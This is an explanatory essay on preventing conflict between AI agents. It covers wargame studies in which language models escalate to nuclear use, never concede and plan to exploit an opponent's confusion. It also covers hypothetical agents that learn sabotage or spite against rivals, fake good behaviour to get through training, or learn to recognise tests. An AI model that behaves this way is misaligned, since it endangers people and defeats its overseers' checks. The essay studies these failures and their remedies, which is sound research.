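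Torges compares this with research on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The average offer among groups of Western university students was usually between 42% and 48% of the money, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. People who grow up in different places seem to learn different ideas of a reasonable offer, and separately trained agents might too.

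Torges argues that if these differences are left for more capable agents to sort out, the agents will first have to bargain over which bargaining rule to share, because every rule favours somebody. Waiting may also make agreement harder. Developers today know little about which rule would favour their own systems, and Torges thinks this ignorance makes it easier for them to agree.

In the earlier example of two agents sharing 100 units of computing power, the Nash solution gives them 50 each and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 and 33. Suppose two developers pick a rule before they know which of the two agents will be theirs, and think both possibilities equally likely. Either rule then gives each developer 50 units on average, so they have no reason to argue about which to adopt. Once they know, whichever developer gives way gets about 17 units less than under the rule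 they prefer.

### Would capable agents correct their own flaws?

An optimist can reply that any agent able to do serious damage could also notice such weaknesses and rewrite the faulty part of itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk partly agrees. It expects advanced AIs to use good bargaining safeguards by default, but considers this too uncertain to rely on given the stakes, partly for DiGiovanni's reason that skill at other problems may not carry over to bargaining. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about bargaining, even when given plenty of background material, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

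The optimist's reply is more convincing for overconfidence than for spite. An overconfident agent loses things it wants, so it has a reason to correct its estimates, provided it survives its first mistake. A spiteful agent has no similar reason to remove its spite, because it would then stop pursuing something it values.

The Center on Long-Term Risk holds that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting either. Suppose Rose's program inspected Bill's yesterday and will give her cap away only if it predicted that his program would give too. Bill's program follows causal decision theory and is now considering whether to rewrite itself. By its own standard, it should become cooperative towards programs that inspect it from now on, but it should still keep the cap when it deals with Rose's, because nothing it does now can change yesterday's prediction. If Rose's program predicted this,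 both programs keep their caps and get 1 instead of 2.

More thought would not necessarily change this, because Bill's program uses causal decision theory to judge every replacement for it. An optimist might answer that a capable agent would ask which theory is correct, as a philosopher does, instead of relying on the theory it already has. Nobody knows whether AI agents will do this. If they don't, the habits of the first systems could persist in much more powerful ones.

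A simpler option for a loyal agent is to ask people before it does anything irreversible. This would prevent many mistakes, but waiting for an answer would put the agent at a disadvantage to its competitors, as redesigning itself would. The people it asks may not understand the commitment they are approving, or may want to make a reckless threat themselves. An agent with an unintended goal might not ask at all.

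Torges also describes how compatible systems could emerge without much foresight. Two developers release systems that interact badly, and each adjusts its later versions until the problems are fixed. This works only if the early failures are small and progress is gradual enough for the lessons to apply to later systems. Developers could also look for such failures in simulated crises, which would avoid real damage.

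### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, for 329 turns in all.

On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted the list from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn.

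The leaders almost always escalated far up this list. In 95% of games, at least one leader used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7% of choices.

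Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, which included alerts as well as strikes. They did so 18% of the time once a leader had used tactical nuclear weapons. These rates alone don't show that the nuclear moves backfired, since leaders made them in crises that were already getting worse.

Payne also concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Since each pair played only one game, it is more cautious to conclude that the effect of credibility depends on what an agent has a reputation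 for doing. GPT-5.2 was known for restraint in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage of that restraint.

Deadlines changed the results dramatically. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

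GPT-5.2 faced Gemini more often in the games with deadlines, which may have helped it. But it also won all three games against Claude with deadlines, after losing all three without them. In one game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, just before the deadline. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

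Accidental escalation happened in 18 of the 21 games, and some leaders planned to exploit their opponent's confusion about it. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that this could be useful.

All-out nuclear war broke out three times, but a model chose it only once, when Gemini did so by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that was still extreme enough for an accident to turn it into all-out war.

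### Flawed judgement or sensible play?

The models' aggression may have been a reasonable response to the game. Every game had a winner and a loser, and the agents could not make binding promises or prove that an accident was unintended. Agents that showed restraint also tended to lose. Payne acknowledges that the states were fictional and the conditions for victory artificial.

Suppose a leader is certain to lose at the deadline unless it launches a nuclear attack. The attack has a 30% chance of winning the game and a 70% chance of leading to total war. If total war counts as no worse than any other defeat, the leader should attack, since attacking can only improve its expected result. But if a win is worth 100, an ordinary defeat 0 and total war −1,000, an attack is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 1,000 = −670, and the leader should accept defeat. With these values, it should attack only if its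 chance of winning is above about 91%.

The refusal to concede is ambiguous for the same reason. Giving up a little territory to avoid a war is pointless if only victory counts, but refusing every concession in every losing position is hard to defend if survival counts for much more than victory. Payne did not specify how much the leaders should value survival or territory, so this was left to the models. The scenarios also encouraged boldness, for example with a warning to one leader that its opportunity might not come again.

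The models' forecasts are better evidence of poor judgement, because a wrong forecast is a mistake whatever the leader wants. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 might be desperate but predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike and won. Gemini once warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real attack, then failed to predict the attack when it came. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and escalated sharply on the same turn.

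These models could therefore identify a danger without acting on it. Similarly, capable agents may notice their own flaws but not correct them. The simulation is much weaker evidence about whether the models would fight when a settlement clearly served their goals better. But it suggests that they show little restraint of their own in a contest that looks like a game to be won.

### Fifty words that reduced escalation

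Earlier research suggests that simple instructions can change this behaviour. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues reported that several language models, including GPT-4, escalated in a simulated 14-day crisis, sometimes to nuclear strikes. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused that wargame to test some simple remedies.

One small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight nations. Each nation received points for its actions, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They also tried three additions to its instructions, each about 50 words or fewer, at a temperature of 1. They ran every version ten times.

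| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model about escalation made little difference, but making it think about how to de-escalate helped a lot. The model may have needed a reason to use what it knew more than it needed new information. Once it had to think about de-escalation, there were no more nuclear attacks, though these had been rare to begin with. The crises still got worse over the 14 days, but more slowly.

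Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their experiment is too narrow to support that. It used one model and one peaceful starting point, and it did not measure whether nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to everybody would have scored very well. Every nation also received the same instructions, whereas a government that restrained its own AI adviser could not be sure that its rivals had done the same. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost every time.

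Lowering a model's temperature is not a general remedy either, because it makes the model choose its most likely response more often. This helps if that response is mild and the dangerous ones are rare, but if the most likely response were an attack, the model would attack more often.

### Asking the same question five times

Wargames combine many decisions, so it is hard to tell whether a model is aggressive or is responding to an aggressive opponent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests single decisions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended an action from a short list, with no correct answers and no winner.

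In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It also recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58%).

This looks much calmer than Payne's simulation, but repeated decisions explain some of the difference. In Payne's average game, the two leaders made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include at least one nuclear attack. The remaining gap, between 45% and 95%, could come from the pressure to win, the way each side reacted to the other, or differences between the models.

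Jensen and colleagues also asked every model each question five times, randomly reordering the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it all five times in about 44% of cases (0.85<sup>5</sup>). Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike made three of the models more likely to recommend one.

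Some of this variation may be reasonable, because a sensible adviser could give different countries different advice, but different answers to an identical question are harder to defend. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to advise than to decide. But an official who asks once would not learn that the model might have answered differently a minute later.

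### Evidence that restraint is keeping pace

These studies do not form a trend, because they used different models, games and measures. To find one, researchers would have to run the same crisis simulations on each new generation of models and compare the results with the models' growing ability to do damage.

The crises would need some changes first. Both sides should have a settlement available that they prefer to war, and the instructions should specify how bad war is. The researchers should assign deadlines at random to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Some games should let a leader prove that an accident was unintended. It would be encouraging if newer models reached the settlement more often, especially under a deadline and against unfamiliar opponents, without giving in to every threat. If they became better at attacking but settled no more often, their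 ability to do damage would be growing faster than their ability to avoid conflict.

Early commitments need a separate test because a wargame may end before their effects appear. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to check whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they are overconfident about unsettled questions in bargaining theory. If a model asked for time, or for a person's opinion, before binding a successor, that would be some evidence for the optimists' view. The evidence would be stronger if the model did so even when delay put it at a disadvantage.

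The rate of failure would also have to become very low. Suppose AI agents face 1,000 decisions that could lead to disaster, and people will accept a total risk of 1%. Each decision can then carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would need roughly 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the risk is that low. Jensen and colleagues asked each model 47,570 questions in their benchmark, which is large by the standards of this research.

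The acceptable rate of dangerous mistakes also falls as people hand more decisions to AI agents. If a new generation makes half as many of these mistakes per decision but handles ten times as many decisions, the expected number of mistakes is five times higher.

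## Bargaining methods that limit the damage when talks fail

Even capable agents may make incompatible demands, because neither can be sure what the other will demand. Designers can still limit the damage when this happens. In the prize example, suppose A and B have each locked in a demand for 60. The demands add up to 120, so talks fail, and a real fight would leave A with 50 and B with 30 on average. If they had committed beforehand to settle any failed negotiation with a simulated fight at the same odds, A would average 60 and B 40. Each would be 10 better off without having lowered its demand.

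Agents could use the simulated war described earlier to settle a disagreement about who would win. Here they use it only after bargaining has failed. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees a historical precedent in single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) called this kind of arrangement a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. It is "safe" because nobody has to forecast how the bargaining will go. The simulated fight qualifies if the agents bargain exactly as they would have without it. Nothing then changes when talks succeed, and each agent gains 10 on average when they fail.

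### The same choices with a harmless clash

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts and cannot predict what its commission will do. A commission can send an army to demand the desert, or it can refrain and defend its own borders. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
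|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also make the same choices without raising armies. If both then demanded the desert, there would be no war and each would get 1. But an unarmed country loses badly to an armed one, so neither commission would disarm by itself.

The safe improvement is for each country to give its commission two orders, provided the other country does the same. The commission must not raise an army, and it must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it gave each side −3. The commissions now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But when both demand the desert, the countries really get 1 each instead of −3. If the chance of a clash is *x*, each country gains 4*x* on average, and neither has to know *x*.

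The pretended loss is essential because, if the commissions used the true value of 1, each would do better by demanding whatever the other did, so both would always demand. A country whose commission would otherwise have won the desert, worth 2, would then get only 1.

The argument assumes that the commissions play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. That is reasonable for software that responds only to payoffs, but less reasonable for an agent that knows one of the losses is a pretence. Each country also has to convince the other that its commission is following these strange orders, which would require a close look at how the commission makes decisions.

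*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) presents a way to avoid both the pretence and the inspection. In its example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim it by announcement or by sending its navy. The countries agree to write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then take the real actions they promised in advance for that combination of choices.

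| Choices on paper | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The agreement turns a payoff of *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, which is never lower than *v* for payoffs up to 5, the most either country could get. Some of the extra value comes from letting one country, chosen by lot, control the whole seaway, which is worth more undivided. The differences between payoffs all shrink by the same proportion, so the countries should make the same choices as they would have without the agreement. Everyone can see afterwards whether the countries kept their promises, so one that broke them could face a court penalty or a damaged reputation.

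Under the agreement, if both countries choose their navies on paper, they toss a coin and fight a real war half the time. Failure must still harm them, because otherwise they would choose more aggressively.

### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal protects against threats in a similar way. Designers give an agent something harmless to care about, so that others threaten that instead of the things that matter. In Clifton's example, an AI responds to a threat to simulate clouds as it would to a threat against its overseer's real values.

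Suppose an extortionist demands 20 from A and threatens to destroy records worth 50 to A's owners. Carrying out the threat would cost the extortionist 4. A gives in 70% of the time, so its owners lose 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 on average.

Now suppose A's designers make it dislike a particular simulation of clouds as much as it dislikes losing the records, and running the simulation would cost the extortionist only 3. If the extortionist threatens to run it, A still gives in 70% of the time. The extortionist collects the same amount as before and spends less on carrying out threats, so it prefers the new threat. A's owners now lose only the 14 that A hands over, because the simulation doesn't harm them.

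This works only if A gives in to both threats equally often. If A gave in less often to threats about clouds, the extortionist would go back to threatening the records, and if A gave in more often, it would attract more threats. The extortionist may also doubt that A really dislikes clouds. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests compensating threateners for that risk by making the harmless threat easy enough to carry out.

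Clifton's worry that better commitment technology strengthens threats also applies to surrogate goals. Once A has refused, destroying the records leaves the extortionist 4 worse off and gains it nothing. If the extortionist can't bind itself to carry out the threat, A can ignore it and lose nothing. But the technology that lets A prove it has a new goal might also let the extortionist bind itself. The surrogate goal then reduces the loss from 29 to 14, but without the technology the loss would have been 0. Surrogate goals are therefore useful where binding threats are already possible, but they are a poor argument for making commitments easier in general. The Center wants cooperative commitments to develop faster than coercive ones. That may be hard to arrange, since a device that binds an agent to its instructions works for both kinds.

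### When an agent would choose to take part

A scheme that benefits everyone still has to attract each agent separately. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, worked out when it would. In their model, each agent submits a program that can read the other's. A "renegotiation program" adds a fallback to an ordinary bargaining program, and it works as follows:

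1. It checks whether the other program also has a fallback. If not, it bargains as usual.
2. If so, it works out what the two ordinary programs would have done.
3. If the result is wasteful and both fallbacks name the same better outcome, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it keeps the original result.

For example, two AI assistants might each insist on their own principal's favourite time for a meeting, so no meeting takes place. If both assistants have the same third time as their fallback, and each principal prefers that time to no meeting, the principals meet then.

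Adding a fallback can only help an agent, as long as others don't treat it worse for having one. This holds even if the agents misjudge each other, because DiGiovanni and colleagues assume only that each agent does its best given its own beliefs. But the result depends on three conditions.

**Demands must not rise.** A fallback, such as replacing a real fight with a simulated one, might make agents greedy, just as insurance can make people careless. A fallback that seldom works can then cause more fights than it prevents. In the Chicken example, an agent that holds firm gains 8 if the other gives way and loses 2 if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 21% chance that a simulated fight will replace a real one, and the agents must choose before they know whether it will. Holding firm against a firm opponent is now worth 2.1 more on average, which more than offsets the loss of 2. Both agents should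 therefore always hold firm, and they have a real fight in 79% of meetings. Without the fallback, there is an equilibrium in which each holds firm 80% of the time, and they fight in only 64% of meetings. If they still held firm 80% of the time with the fallback, it would cut real fights to 51%.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidate rules for preventing this. Under "participation independence", an agent demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart participates. Under "foreknowledge independence", it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its counterpart would not participate. The Center has not settled whether the second rule is necessary. The Chicken example suggests that it is, at least for protecting agents that meet others outside the scheme. The greedy agents satisfy the first rule because they hold firm against everybody, but they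 violate the second.

The second rule also affects when an agent should adopt a surrogate goal. If it adopts the goal before deciding what to demand, it will care about the threats its demands may provoke. If its designers fix the demands first, knowing that the threats will be harmless, they have little reason to keep the demands moderate.

**Agents that opt out must not punish those that take part.** A might fear that an opponent without a fallback will see A's fallback as a sign of weakness and demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this implausible, because A's program treats such an opponent exactly as it would if A had no fallback. The agenda leaves more room for doubt, because an opponent afraid of being exploited might avoid studying A closely and rely on a crude sign, such as whether A uses these schemes at all.

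**Each agent must be able to check what the other would have done without the scheme.** B needs to know that A would have demanded 60 anyway. A program that can read A's code could find out, but a person or an AI that cannot interpret A's neural network might not. Surrogate goals may be easier to check if A's developers hand all the bargaining to an AI with the new goal, since B would then only have to verify that the goal had changed. The Center still has to work out whether this is enough.

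### Choosing among rival schemes

Agents can also disagree about the fallback. In Chicken, A wants a fallback that gives A 68 and B 32, while B wants one that gives A 52 and B 48. Either proposal is better for both agents than a fight, which gives A 50 and B 30, but they fight if each insists on its own. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an agent can accept whatever scheme the other proposes, provided no safe improvement on it remains. Even the scheme an agent likes less usually removes the conflict.

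DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial solution that requires less. Each agent lists many outcomes it would accept, and the two choose an outcome on both lists that they cannot jointly improve on. Both agents list only outcomes that are at least as good for both as a fight. A lists all of those that give B no more than 32, which B could have had by giving way, and B lists all of those that give A no more than 52. The best outcome on both lists gives A 52 and B 32.

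A risks little by making this offer, because B gets no more from it than from conceding and so has no reason to bargain harder in the hope of getting it. Yudkowsky's randomised refusal of unfair demands relies on similar reasoning. A's list also includes its favourite outcome, 68 to 32, in case B will accept it.

Under the model's assumptions, each agent gets at least what it would get by conceding completely, which is its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. The guarantee is modest in Chicken, where the guaranteed averages of 52 and 32 add up to 84 out of 100. The agents could reach the same averages by drawing lots, with an 80% chance of a real fight and a 20% chance of a 60 to 40 split. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that for some beliefs the agents get no more than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

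The value of the guarantee depends on how much worse a fight is than surrender. If each agent could demand the entire prize, surrender would be worth 0, and a guarantee of at least 0 would not help agents that average 50 and 30 from fighting. But if each would lose 1,000 in a fight, the same guarantee would remove nearly all of the danger.

The Center on Long-Term Risk says the published method also needs a fix. The method offers the minimum to any opponent using the same general type of program, even one that renegotiates more aggressively because it has so little to lose. Offering the minimum only to opponents that show restraint should solve this, but the Center has not yet confirmed it formally.

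### Flawed counterparts

Most of these schemes need a counterpart that understands them, takes part and keeps its word. A flawed agent might fail at any of these, but some flaws don't remove its reason to take part. The table shows how B would value a real fight and a simulated one if its actual chance of winning were 0.4.

| B's flaw | Real fight | Simulated fight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 |
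| Thinks its chance of winning is 0.6 | 50 | 60 |
| Mild spite (*s* = 0.5) | 5 | 10 |
| Cares only about the difference between its result and A's (*s* = 1) | −20 | −20 |
| Ignores the cost of fighting because its principal pays | 40 | 40 |
| Cares only about how many real fights it wins | 0.4 wins | 0 wins |

An overconfident B might reject every ordinary settlement, but it gains as much from the scheme as a sound B does. A B with an unintended goal may gain less or nothing. The scheme therefore limits damage from false beliefs better than damage from unintended goals.

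Spite undermines surrogate goals more easily. In the extortion example, the extortionist saves 1 by running the simulation of clouds instead of destroying the records. If it values each unit of the owners' loss at *s*, destroying the records gives it 50*s* in satisfaction, so it will prefer the real threat if *s* is above 0.02. The surrogate goal would still work on an extortionist that only wanted to frustrate A, since A does dislike the clouds.

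Even a counterpart that likes the scheme may break its promise. Suppose B accepts the result of a simulated fight if it wins but starts a real fight if it loses. If A keeps its own promise, it gets a real fight worth 50 with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, an average of 30, compared with 50 from fighting at the start. A should therefore agree to a simulation only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word.

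A fallback that splits the prize 60 to 40 needs less trust, because B gets 40 by honouring it and only 30 by fighting. But the two sides must first agree on the odds, which overconfident agents will not do. An agent that doubts its counterpart's judgement would want the simulated fight, one that doubts its counterpart's honesty would want the split, and one that doubts both has no reliable fallback.

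A lack of understanding is less of an obstacle when one side can make the improvement alone. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob. She would normally hide loopholes in the text, so Bob insists on a simple contract that limits the damage but suits both of them less well. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. Each of them then gets a payoff 1 higher than before, whatever combination of demands they make. Bob only has to believe the promise and respond sensibly to it, without knowing anything about safe Pareto improvements.

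One-sided improvements are the most promising of these methods for dealing with flawed agents, but they exist only in some situations. Alice can reduce the waste on her own because her option to cheat caused it. If both sides have locked in a demand for 60, neither can replace the real fight with a simulated one without the other's cooperation.

### Agents with different standards of fairness

Rational agents can also fail to agree because they have learned different ideas of what is fair. Clifton suggests drawing on "norm-adaptive policies", which Stastny and colleagues proposed in 2021. An agent with such a policy can change its standard of fairness when its counterpart follows a different one.

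In the earlier dispute over 100 units of computing power, A's standard gives A 67 units, and B's gives each of them 50. If neither is willing to adapt, they get nothing. If only one is willing, they settle on the other's terms. If both are willing, they can draw lots to choose between the two standards.

An agent that adapted to any standard would be easy to exploit, because its opponent could invent one that gave the opponent nearly everything. A can avoid this by considering only standards with some independent justification. If A accepts only these two, it never agrees to less than 50.

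Agents that can adapt still compete, because each would prefer that the other adapt. If B is willing to adapt, A gets 67 by staying rigid and an average of about 58 by being willing to adapt too. If B stays rigid, A gets 50 by adapting and nothing by staying rigid. So A should stay rigid only if it thinks B is more than about 86% likely to adapt.

Agents are this cautious because failing to agree would be so damaging, so a fallback could make them less cautious. If A would get 40 units whenever the two failed to agree, it should stay rigid once it thought B was more than about 55% likely to adapt. Designers who combine the two methods would therefore have to make sure the fallback does not influence which standards an agent is willing to accept.

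### Whether AI agents will use these methods

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 20 April 2026) sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for work on safe Pareto improvements. The center expects capable AIs to adopt these safeguards by default. But even if early commitments don't rule them out, agents might adopt them only after a conflict has broken out.

So far the Center has only anecdotal evidence that current models reason poorly about these methods, and it plans systematic tests. Some will check whether a model understands the idea, for instance by asking whether a given arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement. Others will check whether it suggests one when the situation clearly calls for it, or refuses one because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. The first tests will use ordinary conversations, and in later ones language models will negotiate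 through other agents they instruct.

The tests could show whether a model lacks the idea of surrogate goals or cannot apply it, and these problems need different remedies. A model that has never encountered the idea might improve after reading about it, and the Center intends to try supplying material on it. A model that understands the definition but misjudges incentives would need more help. The Center expects that clear-cut failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining questions, and it is unsure how well the behaviour of today's models predicts that of later ones.

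Correcting these failures could have side effects. A model that had learned to be wary of commitments might put off a commitment that would have made a safe improvement possible. The Center is therefore concentrating on unambiguous mistakes rather than trying to change how models bargain in general.

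## Training, testing and contracts for agents that may be flawed

A fallback such as a simulated fight limits the damage after agents have failed to agree. Designers can also try to prevent the failure, but the remedy has to match the cause. Better training might make an agent less spiteful, for example, but it would not give an honest agent a way to prove that it will keep a promise, as an enforceable contract would.

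### Whether loyal agents would still fight

Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, building AI systems that try to do what their owners want. If this research succeeded, work specifically on conflict might be unnecessary. An aligned agent would take into account the 10 that its owner loses in a fight, and it would be spiteful only if its owner was.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue that loyalty would prevent many conflicts but not all. They consider only "unendorsed" conflict, which the owner would have rejected, on reflection, when deploying the agent. Suppose an agent commits early on to demanding 67 units of computing power and punishing any refusal. Once a rival refuses, the owner may see no better option than to carry out the punishment. The conflict is still unendorsed, because the owner would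 have rejected the commitment at deployment.

A loyal agent will start such a conflict only if it lacks some skill that cooperation requires or misunderstands what its owner wants. It could misunderstand how bad a particular war would be, or how the owner would want to approach a difficult bargaining problem. Consulting the owner must also fail to prevent the fight.

Suppose a loyal agent makes a dangerous mistake in 10% of serious disputes, and consulting its owner catches 80% of these mistakes. Then 2% of serious disputes end in unendorsed conflict. But an agent that doesn't see why a commitment is dangerous won't warn its owner, who may then approve it. If consultation catches only 20% of the mistakes, 8% of serious disputes end in unendorsed conflict. Loyalty is therefore a better remedy for bad goals than for mistakes that neither the agent nor its owner recognises.

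To address those mistakes, Clifton suggests writing a manual that tells overseers which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in a loyal AI. At first, it might rule out some topics, such as bargaining with distant superintelligences. The manual would only have to keep early systems from locking in something catastrophic before they understood it, not solve bargaining theory.

One objection is that people could leave this research to loyal AI assistants, which would do it much faster. Clifton and colleagues accept that this is a reason to postpone some questions and to concentrate on how to use such assistants well. But an assistant could not undo a binding commitment that somebody made before it finished the research.

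Owners may also want to fight. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that loyal AIs would inherit their owners' conflicts and act on them too quickly for people to settle them. It concludes that only democratic procedures could resolve such disputes, because people would not accept a ruling from somebody else's AI. The point about speed is good, but the conclusion is too strong, since rivals sometimes accept an arbitrator that neither controls. Clifton and colleagues leave these conflicts out because changing an AI does little good if its owner wants to fight.

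### Training without a reward for sabotage

Designers may be able to make agents less prone to conflict even if they fail to make them loyal. They might not know what goal an agent will learn, but they can see whether its training rewards harming others.

Clifton and colleagues imagine two AI systems that each guard a vault and report on its contents. The overseers keep whichever system earns the higher reward, so each gains by lowering the other's. A system might learn to report truthfully, or it might learn only to make the overseers believe that all is well. Either way, it faces the same pressure to sabotage its rival, and that pressure would end if the overseers stopped choosing between the systems in this way. Similarly, someone watching human evolution could have predicted that people would sometimes want to harm or help each other, without knowing what else they would care about.

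Developers still need a way to choose the best agent. In the earlier example of how spite might develop, sabotage lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and its rival's by 3, so it helps an agent survive when two candidates play each other and the higher scorer is kept. The developers could instead put the candidates in separate copies of the environment, with the same opponents, and compare their scores. Sabotaging an opponent would then lower a candidate's score by 1 point and leave the other candidate's score unchanged.

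This has to happen early, because an AI that already has settled goals might behave well only to get through training, in which case new rewards would change its behaviour but not its goals. The number of kinds of rivalry an agent meets also matters. Resentment of one particular opponent is less dangerous than a general habit of working out what others want and preventing it. Clifton and colleagues think that an agent trained in several competitive environments is more likely to learn the general habit, because that habit is simpler than a separate grudge against each opponent. So far this is an argument from incentives, and we can't tell from it how strong the effect would be in practice.

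### Searching for rare failures

An agent may behave well in ordinary tests and still be dangerous in a few unusual situations. Clifton therefore recommends adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make an agent behave badly and then train it to do better in them.

Suppose an agent makes a reckless threat in one out of 1,000 situations. A test of 500 random situations has only a 39% chance of revealing such a threat. If a search finds a type of situation in which the agent makes these threats 5% of the time, 60 tests of that type have a 95% chance of revealing at least one.

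Different flaws make different situations tempting. For a spiteful agent, the tempting situation might be facing a helpless rival. For an agent with a crude decision rule, it might be facing an opponent whose behaviour makes the rule produce absurd results, as with the two pricing programs that kept raising their prices in response to each other, without limit.

A tester can detect overconfidence without knowing the right answer. The tester gives the same model a dispute twice, once as A's representative and once as B's, and asks it to estimate its side's chance of winning. The two estimates should add up to 100%. If they are 65% and 55%, the model overestimates its side's chances by an average of 10 percentage points. It might negotiate badly against a copy of itself, even if both have read the same file.

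Training an agent on the failures that testers find might only teach it to recognise the tests. Developers should therefore keep some types of situation out of training and use them only for testing. If failures become rare in the types used for training but not in the types kept out, the flaw is still there.

The people who give feedback need checking too. An angry negotiator may praise an assistant for a hostile reply that the negotiator would regret the next day, and the assistant will learn from the praise.

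### Deciding which partners an agent must handle

Even a sound agent can do badly with a partner it does not understand. An agent cannot be ready for every possible partner, so designers have to specify which partners it should be able to cooperate with.

Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, propose two requirements for such partners when two agents play the same game for a fixed number of rounds. Consistency requires each agent to learn from experience, whatever the other does. Compatibility requires agents from the same population to do well with each other.

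They define a consistent agent as one that very probably keeps its average regret below some small limit. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the best single choice, if its partner had acted the same way. For example, suppose two agents get 2 points each when both choose plan X, 1 each when both choose plan Y, and nothing when their choices differ. If one agent always chooses Y while its partner chooses X in 60 rounds out of 100 and Y in the other 40, it earns 40 points. It would have earned 120 by always choosing X, so its regret is 80, or 0.8 a round.

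Agents can have low regret and still get a poor result. If both choose Y every time, neither has any regret, because switching alone would have earned nothing. Compatibility rules this out by requiring a pair to do nearly as well as they would in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both agents. In this game, that is the equilibrium where both choose X.

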